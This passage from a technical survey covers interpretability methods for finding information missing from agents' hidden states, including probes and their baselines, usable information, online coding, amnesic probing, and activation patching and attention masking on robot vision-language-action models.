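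Poor overlap is another obstacle. Given the hidden state, a trained policy often chooses one action almost every time, which makes the weights very large. If a policy chooses the more likely of two actions 99.9 percent of the time, $\nu$ is about 32. The investigator would have to include random moves in the recordings, as for the consistency checks on value estimates.

These bounds are unnecessary in a simulator that records the colour, because the investigator can calculate the estimate with and without the colour. They are more useful for an agent that learns from records of people who knew more than it does. ExpertTest could first provide evidence that those people used information the agent lacks. A robustness value would then show how strong that information has to be to change a particular conclusion. Benchmarks from known variables would help people who understand the task judge whether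 it could be that strong.

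## What a failed or successful probe shows

Sensitivity analysis can bound the error caused by information missing from an agent's hidden state, but it cannot establish whether the information is missing. If investigators can name the variable that may be missing, they can check more directly with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict the variable from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information about the variable. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the network may have discarded the variable or the probe may have failed to find it.

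### How a probe study works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a T-maze agent still has the signal's colour when it reaches the junction. The study has five steps:

1. Label the variable by running the agent many times and recording the colour on each run.
2. Collect the network's activations on those runs, keeping its weights fixed.
3. Choose a layer of the network and a position, which is a moment in the run or a word in a text. Here the position is the junction, where the agent needs the colour.
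4. Fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of green.
5. Test the probe on situations that it did not see during fitting.

Splitting the recordings at random is an easy mistake to make. An agent's hidden state changes little from one moment to the next, so a random split puts near-copies of the same state in both the training and test sets. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fitting their probes on the first 75 percent of each episode and testing them on the rest.

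A good probe at the junction would fail on only two of the four T-maze agents that always turn towards green, the one with the grey camera and the one with the overwritten memory. A second probe at the starting square would distinguish these two.

### What to compare the score with

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 90 percent of signals are green, a probe that always answers "green" is right 90 percent of the time, so a probe's accuracy has to exceed the frequency of the most common answer.

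A network with random weights is a stricter baseline, because it can pass on much of its input without having learned anything. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech. The probe was 97.8 percent accurate on the trained model and 95.7 percent accurate on a version that kept the word embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above them.

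Researchers can also run the same probe on the raw input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes calling a network's model of the world *learned* only if no equally simple probe can read it from the input. This distinction matters for claims about what training achieved, but it matters less for finding omissions, which depends on whether the colour is available at the junction, however it got there.

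A flexible probe may also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random labels.

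| Probe on ELMo | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give "love" only one label, though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles the task it should calibrate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels drops substantially when the network is untrained. The control score thus depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly measure the probe's own contribution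 to accuracy.

### Why a probe can fail

A failed probe has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible explanation | Further check |
|---|---|
| The network has discarded the variable | Try many probes, layers and positions, and see whether all of them fail |
| The network encodes it nonlinearly | Use a more flexible probe |
| It is spread over several positions | Give the probe the activations from all of them together |
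| It is in another layer | Repeat the study at every layer |
| It is too rare in the data | Collect or construct more examples |

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates several of these. Zhang probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks trained to predict what an Atari game's screen will show next, and scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, a linear probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31, while a linear probe on the output of IRIS's first stage, which is computed from those same pixels, scored 0.83. The pixels must therefore contain the ball's position, even though the first probe could not extract it.

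A probe's success also depends on how the network encodes the variable. At a late stage of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the same variable scored −0.27 and a probe with two hidden layers scored 0.91. Linear scores also varied by layer, from −1.45 at an early stage to 0.81 at the network's narrowest point. An investigator who tried only one probe on one layer could have concluded that the network no longer represented the ball.

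The position a probe reads from matters most in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they keep separate activations for every word they have processed. If the prompt says that the signal was green, an agent might store that fact in the activations at the word "green" and retrieve it only when it chooses a turn. A probe on the words in between could then fail even though the agent still has the information.

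Rarity is a particular problem for safety because a crucial variable may seldom occur. If an ambulance appears in 1 of every 100 scenes, 1,000 recorded scenes contain about ten examples, which must be split between fitting and testing the probe.

### Usable information

Because failure depends on the probe, it makes sense to measure how much a given kind of probe can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this exactly. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of probes, $Y$ the variable and $Z$ the activations. The uncertainty that remains after the best probe in the family has seen the activations is

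$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[z](y)\big]$$

where $f[z](y)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the true value. With $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ for the same quantity when the probe sees nothing, the usable information is the reduction:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

In the T-maze, the colour carries 1 bit of information, because green and purple are equally likely. If the best probe is right on 90 percent of runs and always 90 percent confident, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and 0.53 bits are usable.

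Now suppose the network stores the colour in two activations, $u$ and $v$, each of which is +1 or −1. They are equal after a green signal and opposite after a purple one, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither activation alone is related to the colour, and the best linear probe of the kind described above assigns each colour a probability of 50 percent every time, so it extracts 0 bits. A family that can also use the product $uv$ extracts the full bit, so whether a probe can recover the colour depends on its family.

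Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. In ordinary information theory, processing data can never add information about something else, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. Similarly, if the next layer of the T-maze network computes $uv$, the colour becomes available to a linear probe there. A probe can therefore fail at one layer and succeed at a later one.

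For finding omissions, it is sensible to use a family of probes that resembles the rest of the policy. A linear probe is reasonable if the network computes the scores for the two turns as weighted sums of the probed activations. If several more layers follow, a linear probe is too weak, because those layers could compute $uv$. However, a more flexible family needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the family's complexity and, for typical families, halves when the sample size quadruples.

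### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov grade a representation by how easily a probe learns from it. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. They measure how many bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the version that is easiest to compute, called *online coding*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Send the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, which costs $\log_2K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels.
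2. Let both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to compress the next block. A label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability.
4. Refit the probe on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain.

If the blocks end at $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_S$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

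In an example with 160 T-maze runs, a probe ends up equally accurate on layers A and B but learns faster on A. The table gives the probability the probe assigns to the true colour in each block and the resulting loss.

| Runs | Layer A, probability | Layer A, bits | Layer B, probability | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 |
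| 41–80 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 81–160 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Total | | about 14 | | about 47 |

A layer with no usable information about the colour would need 160 bits. On this scale, the colour is easy to read from A and harder to read from B, a difference that does not show up in the final accuracy.

Description length corrected a misleading accuracy result in ELMo's word-embedding layer. A probe there scored higher on the random control labels (96.3 percent) than on the real parts of speech (93.7 percent), but describing the random labels took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two sets of labels wrongly in eight and description length in none. Description length also separated the trained ELMo (192,000 bits) from the version with random weights (294,000 bits) more clearly than accuracy did.

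Description length treats a variable's absence as a matter of degree, but no length marks the point where the variable counts as discarded. It also measures how quickly a new probe learns from a few examples, whereas the policy may have had millions of training steps to learn to read its own activations. The policy may therefore still be able to use a variable that has a long code.

### Language models and the information in their prompts

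For many language models, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that anything in the prompt ever disappears completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, the word or word fragment from which the model predicts the next one. If $r(s;\theta_T)$ is that state for prompt $s$ after $T$ training steps, then with probability 1

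$$s\ne s'\implies r(s;\theta_T)\ne r(s';\theta_T)$$

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The model is a transformer that reads text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that excludes functions with kinks.
- Its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

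The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any two different prompts, weights that give them different final states. They then show that gradient descent has zero probability of moving the random starting weights into that set.

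Someone could still build a model that violates the theorem, for example by giving two words the same embedding. Rounding the weights to save memory also breaks the theorem's assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in finished models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no pair closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a harder test on two models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in this test or after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits.

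They also recovered prompts from hidden states, using an algorithm that tries candidates for each token until the resulting activations match the recorded ones. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. Although the theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough, nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

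By the theorem, exact aliasing almost surely does not occur between different prompts. If one prompt tells a language-model agent that the signal was green and an otherwise identical prompt says it was purple, the two final states differ. A variable stated in the prompt can therefore be "discarded" only in the sense that the rest of the model cannot use it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, missing information is not the reason.

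*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how little of this information may be practical to extract. Badger froze a language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the 512-token input from only the last token's final state. The second network identified 5.0 percent of the tokens when the frozen transformer had been trained to predict the next token, 4.7 percent when it was untrained, and 33.5 percent when it had been trained to reproduce its input. Badger found similarly poor recovery in larger models.

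The two results are compatible. Badger accepts that different inputs give different states in practice, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse within about 24 hours of computing on one modern processor. This criterion also measures usable information, but it sets a computing budget instead of a family of probes. A low recovery rate for whole texts does not mean that the model has lost the one fact it needs, such as the colour of a signal, which takes up a single bit.

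The theorem covers only what reaches the prompt. An agent that replaces its history with a short note, like the ones in the cooking games, can lose a variable when it writes the note. Nikolaou and colleagues leave models that process images as an open problem, so the theorem does not establish what vision-language-action models retain of a scene. It also does not cover recurrent agents, whose memory can overwrite earlier information.

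### Probes of game-playing agents

Zhang's full results for Breakout show how much the baselines matter. Each entry is the best $R^2$ over all layers, from 10,000 frames.

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
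| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score don't show that the simulators learned anything, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. The results for the ball are more informative. Both simulators make its horizontal position much easier to read than it is from the pixels, but its vertical position remains hard to read even with the nonlinear probe. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, both simulators tracked the ball with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, so the difficulty in Breakout seems to depend on the game as well as the networks' design.

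In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the type of hand, such as a pair, about 80 percent of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so about 98 percent of the time. But the cards determine the type of hand, so a flexible probe could compute it from activations that only list the cards. The nonlinear probe's score would be stronger evidence that the model represents hand type if the same probe did badly on the raw cards.

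Kamel and colleagues also probed for a player's chance of winning, which depends on opponents' hidden cards. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulations, accounting for about a third of the variance. The researchers could not test reliably for straights and flushes because their data contained too few.

In most studies nobody knows whether a variable is really absent, so a failed probe is hard to verify. Simmons-Edler and colleagues came close to producing an absence on purpose. They built a foraging game on Craftax, a fast two-dimensional survival game, in which an agent has to find food and water and avoid predators. The arena is 96 squares wide and 96 high, but the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, so it has to remember where it has been. Its recurrent network has 512 memory units. In addition to the usual reward, they trained it to predict its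 own position $p_t$ relative to where it started, with the penalty

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert^2\big]$$

With this penalty, a linear probe could read the agent's position from its memory, including its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. When the researchers retrained the agent without the penalty, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The agent also performed worse in large arenas, but not in small ones.

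This is stronger evidence of a missing variable than a failed probe alone, because performance dropped where knowing the position should matter most. But without the penalty, the network might still have encoded position nonlinearly. The penalty trains the network to store its position in a form that a small output layer can read, which is the kind of encoding a linear probe detects. The penalty may also have helped learning in other ways. Still, the experiment shows that this agent did not develop a readable record of its position from reward alone, and that a simple change to the training objective was enough to produce one.

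### What a successful probe may be reading

A successful probe may have found a correlate of the variable instead of the variable itself. For example, the habitual T-maze agent remembers only its location. A probe at the junction would decode the colour perfectly on the agent's usual runs, because the location reveals it, but would always be wrong on runs where ice sends the agent to the other route. The held-out situations therefore need to include ones that separate the variable from its correlates.

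Random control labels do not solve this problem. A probe that reads location could not predict a random label for each run, so it would have high selectivity even though the agent has forgotten the colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks' internals, therefore overstates the case when it describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target.

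A better control preserves the label's link to the suspected correlate and breaks only its link to the rest of the hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states that lead to success on a task from those that do not. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes did better than these controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

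In the T-maze, the investigator would shuffle the colours among runs with the same location. This changes nothing on the habitual agent's usual runs, because runs with the same location all had the same colour. The control probe would then do as well as the original, which shows that the investigator cannot separate colour from location using these recordings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the corresponding quantity, the information about a variable that a probe can use beyond what another variable provides.

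Changing the input can also reveal which correlate a network relies on. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, the game that Craftax reimplements. The agent has no memory, yet its estimate of the reward still to come falls as the game progresses and fewer achievements remain. A probe for progress would probably succeed on such a network. But when the researchers swapped the agent's inventory between early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes in 89.1 percent of pairs. The network uses inventory as a stand-in for progress, so its estimate would be too low if the agent started with a full inventory.

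A policy may not use a variable even when a probe can read it accurately, and a better probe score doesn't mean the policy uses the variable more. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed 90 percent of the weights in their foraging agents during training, the probe read position more accurately, but the agents' performance stayed about the same.

### Removing what the probe found

To find out whether a network needs a variable, an investigator can remove it from the activations and watch the behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this for language models. In the simplest kind of removal, the investigator takes the direction $\hat w$ that a linear probe uses and subtracts that part of the hidden state $h$:

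$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Removing one direction is usually not enough to show whether an agent needs a variable. If a T-maze network stores the colour in two separate activations, a probe may use only one of them. Deleting that activation disables the old probe, but a new probe can read the colour from the other. The agent may then fail or carry on as before, depending on which copy it relied on, so neither outcome shows whether it needs the colour.

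In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found this problem in small networks trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combine permutations, or count open brackets. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the original in almost every case. Amnesic probing therefore repeats the removal, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than chance.

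Repeated removal reversed the conclusions on the first two tasks. Deleting one direction had lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9 percent, which suggested that they hardly used the variable. Deleting the full set of directions eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of their advantage over chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Deleting the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9 percent, so the damage was specific to the variable.

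Removing a variable has side effects, so it must be compared with deleting random directions. On the bracket task, Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions in a layer and still had not removed the variable completely. Deleting 100 random directions reduced the networks' advantage by 31 to 64 percent, which means that much of the damage from deleting that many directions had nothing to do with brackets. In somewhat larger pretrained models, removal reached chance within the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 cases.

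*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the full procedure with two other removal methods. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average activations for each value of the variable, and LEACE makes the smallest change that removes all linear information about the variable. Both removed more of the target and distorted the rest of the representation less than the original method did. They also passed the comparison with random removal, which the original method failed.

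All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. In one of Jiang's networks, deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It must have kept the variable in nonlinear form or taken it from activations outside the probed layer and position. An investigator who relied on the failed probe would have wrongly concluded that the variable was missing.

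## When a variable is encoded but does not control the action

A probe at the T-maze junction can read the colour both from the agent whose turn does not depend on it and from the agent whose bias towards green outweighs its effect. To tell them apart, an investigator can change the activations during a run and observe the effect on the action or on the scores that determine it.

### Three ways to intervene

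*Activation patching* takes two runs that differ in the variable of interest and replaces activations in one, the recipient, with those from the other, the donor, at chosen layers and tokens. The network then computes everything after that point as usual. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched all 1,152 of a vision-language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time on 200 pairs of runs. It then ranked the heads by how much each patch favoured the expected answer.

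For a robot, the effect of a patch needs a scale. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares three paths of the arm: the original path $\tau_o$, the path after the patch $\tau_{\text{patch}}$, and the path $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ that the arm takes when the instruction names the other object in the scene. The shift is

$$E=\frac{\langle\tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_o,\;\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\rangle}{\lVert\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\rVert^2}$$

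When the paths differ only in their end points, $E$ is 0.25 if the reference ends 20 cm further left and the patch moves the end point 5 cm left. A negative value means the patch moved the arm in the opposite direction.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, $h'=h+\alpha v$. The vector can be a probe's direction or the difference between the average activations for two values of the variable. In the second case, $\alpha=1$ shifts the activations by as much as they differ on average between the two values.

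*Attention masking* blocks some of the routes by which information passes between tokens in a transformer, without changing the input. Each token receives information from other tokens through attention, which gives each of them a weight. Masking sets the weights for the chosen routes to zero.

In the T-maze example, suppose the overridden agent's bias (3 points for green) and the signal (1 point for the matching goal) affect the scores through separate pathways.

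| Intervention at the junction on a purple run | Discarded | Unused | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in activations from a green run | No effect | No effect on the scores | Scores change from 3–1 to 4–0, same turn |
| Steer further towards purple | No direction to steer along | No effect on the scores | Purple's score rises, and the turn changes once it exceeds 3 |
| Block the signal's route | No effect | No effect | Purple's score falls to 0, same turn |
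| Block the bias's route | The agent guesses | The agent guesses | The agent turns towards purple |

Only the overridden agent starts turning correctly when its bias is blocked. The discarded and unused cases respond the same way, so the investigator still needs a probe to tell them apart. Two of the four interventions affect the overridden agent without changing its turn, so an investigator who watched only the turn would miss their effect.

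### Robots that keep going to the original object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked for this kind of fault in robots. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are also trained to predict future camera images. They recorded which object the robot approached and whether it completed the task with that object.

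| Setting | Model | Approached requested object | Completed task with it | Approached original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
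| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots usually went to the wrong object and handled it competently, so clumsiness does not explain the result.

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly. However, the probes read the average activation of the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. Their success shows that those positions retain some information about the name, but it does not show that this information reaches the part of the network that computes movements, or that the network has located the named object in the image.

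The instruction still had some effect on that computation. Jiang and colleagues applied each model's final action readout to activations from its earlier layers and compared the results under different instructions. Naming another object in the scene changed these intermediate predictions in all four models, though generally less than a random sentence did. The measure captures only the size of the change, so it cannot show whether the predictions moved towards the requested object.

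Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention. For π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 25.6 to 27.9 percent of the total on LIBERO and 9.7 percent on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, they supplied 18.5 to 23.4 percent on LIBERO and 13.5 percent on the real robot. A small share is weak evidence that the policy ignores the instruction, because most of the visual contribution may serve any grasp while a few words determine which object to grasp. In one example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues state that their attention evidence does not establish a causal mechanism.

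Even the robot's destination is ambiguous, because tasks in LIBERO-Object, the simulated suite they used, place the target at one of only two positions. The requested object's position during training is therefore often where the original object stands now. A robot that goes there may be ignoring the instruction or using it to recall the position from training.

### A grounded target that loses to a remembered place

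Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by choosing scenes in which the requested object's training place differed from the original object's position, and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the original object's position in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. But π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 went to the requested object's training place in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes, respectively. These three models use the instruction, but mainly to retrieve the requested object's training place.

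The researchers then kept the original instruction but swapped the positions of its target and another object. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 episodes. Only π0.5 sometimes reached the moved target. Of the five models whose attention was measured, it was also the only one in which attention from the object's name clearly followed the object. That attention was 6.4 times the average for the image, compared with 0.8 times in π0.

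This suggests that π0.5 can locate the named object, but attention alone does not show that the location influences the arm. Zhang and colleagues therefore masked two routes from the instruction to the action:

- On the *grounding pathway*, image tokens read the instruction, and action tokens then read the image tokens.
- On the *direct pathway*, action tokens read the instruction themselves.

They ran 200 episodes with each mask. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where other tasks' targets had been during training, so the reach count below excludes those two tasks, though the success count includes them.

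| Mask | π0.5 reaches moved object | π0.5 goes to old place | π0.5 completes task | π0 reaches moved object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 | 0 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | 2 |

Masking the grounding pathway eliminated the 29 reaches, so π0.5 had been using the object's location to make them. Masking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches, so that pathway had been pulling the arm away. Masking both eliminated almost all the reaches, so the extra ones also depended on the grounding pathway. This pattern indicates that the location was overridden rather than unused. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave 35 reaches with no mask, 0 with the grounding pathway masked and 71 with the direct pathway masked.

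Damage from the mask is unlikely to explain the rise in completed tasks from 15 to 81. The researchers also had the action tokens read a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. On a task with orange juice, the gripper went to another object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read that object's instruction. It never went there when the action tokens read the correct instruction or no instruction.

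π0 fails for a different reason. Removing the direct pathway did not release any reaches, so there is no sign of a correct signal waiting behind a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the object's name and measured how the image tokens changed. In π0.5, tokens at the named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as tokens showing neither object. In π0, they changed only about half as much. π0 receives both the name and the image but does not seem to combine them into a usable location for the named object. That is closest to a discarded variable, although a form of the location that these tests cannot detect remains possible. The difference was already present before the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, and the arm's behaviour alone would not have revealed it.

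### Turning the masks into a repair

The same masks can correct π0.5 while it runs. Its action expert starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a sequence of movements. The direction of each step is the predicted velocity $v$. Zhang and colleagues compute $v$ again with each pathway masked and take the differences as the two pathways' effects:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no grounding}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}}$$

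They then replace the velocity with

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

where $a=5$ strengthens grounding and $b=1$ removes the direct pathway's effect. Suppose that positive numbers point towards the moved object, and that $v$ is −2, or −3 without grounding and +1 without the direct pathway. The effects are then +1 and −3, and the corrected velocity is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the arm heads for the object.

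This repair, called Pathway-Separated Guidance, needs no retraining and no information about where the object is.

| Test | Reaches target: before | Reaches target: after | Completes task: before | Completes task: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0% | 52.6% | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Moved objects, average of three suites | 62.6% | 76.5% | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| New request in the same scene | 44.6% | 50.4% | 29.6% | 34.3% |
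| Original tasks | – | – | 96.7% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose $a$ and $b$ using some of the starting positions from the evaluation, which may slightly inflate the results. The repaired policy reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none, but did not improve on the BBQ sauce. Before the repair, the name "BBQ sauce" drew little attention to the right object, so the repair had little grounding to amplify. The attention example from Jiang and colleagues also used the BBQ sauce, so it may not be typical.

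Strengthening the whole instruction can make the agent less likely to reach for a moved object, because it also strengthens the agent's tendency to reach for the object's old location. An earlier method that strengthens the whole instruction reduced the number of reaches to the moved alphabet soup from 21 out of 50 to 5 out of 50.

### Splitting the regret of a language-model agent

With a language-model agent, there may be no arm whose path reveals a conflict. Okcu and colleagues instead ask how much of the agent's loss comes from uncertainty about the state, and how much from acting against what it appears to know. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's estimated belief that the state is $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ be the estimated value of where action $a$ leads. If the agent takes action $a_t$, its expected regret compared with the best action in each state is

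$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_a g(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_q\big[g(s,a_t)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting the value of the best single action under the belief, $\max_a\mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a)]$, splits this into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_a\mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a_t)]}_{R}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_a g(s,a)\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a)]}_{I}$$

$R$ is the *belief-action gap*, the loss from not taking the best action given the belief. $I$ is the *value of perfect state information*, the value of information when the variable is the whole state. Neither part can be negative.

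Suppose a T-maze agent turns towards green after a purple signal. If its activations show with certainty that the signal was purple, $R$ is 2 and $I$ is 0. If they contain no trace of the colour, the belief is 50–50, so $R$ is 0 and $I$ is 1. The split therefore shows whether the agent encodes the colour, but not whether an encoded colour is unused or overridden, because $R$ is 2 in both cases.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI language model, in a text-based grid where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes and inferred its values from its choices. Across 3,194 decisions, they compared the action the model chose when forced to act before any reasoning with the action it chose after reasoning.

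| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

They conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The estimates are too weak to establish this. On states not used to fit them, the probes identified the agent's exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. Yet the prompt shows the whole grid, including the agent's position, so the extra uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the model. A worse probe can produce the reported pattern by itself. If a probe in the T-maze gives purple a probability of 90 percent and the agent turns towards green, $R$ is 1.6 and $I$ is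 0.2. If a less accurate probe gives purple only 60 percent, $R$ falls to 0.4 and $I$ rises to 0.8, although the agent has not changed.

The values have a similar problem. Okcu and colleagues fitted one value model to the choices before reasoning and another to those after it. The first predicted 29.2 percent of unseen choices among four actions and the second predicted 45.2 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent. Choices tend to appear more consistent under a model that predicts them better, so part of the fall in $R$ could come from the better fit.

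The same work also offers more direct evidence of a gap, though on a small scale. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction but still chose to move that way. The work presents these cases as illustrations, not as a measure of how often this happens.

### Checking that an action follows the decisive fact

If an agent's state appears as text, the investigator can also edit it directly. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, calls an action *causally bound* to a fact if it changes correctly when the fact changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The score is the share of correct actions after a relevant change minus the share of unnecessary changes after an irrelevant one, so an agent gains nothing by changing its action every time.

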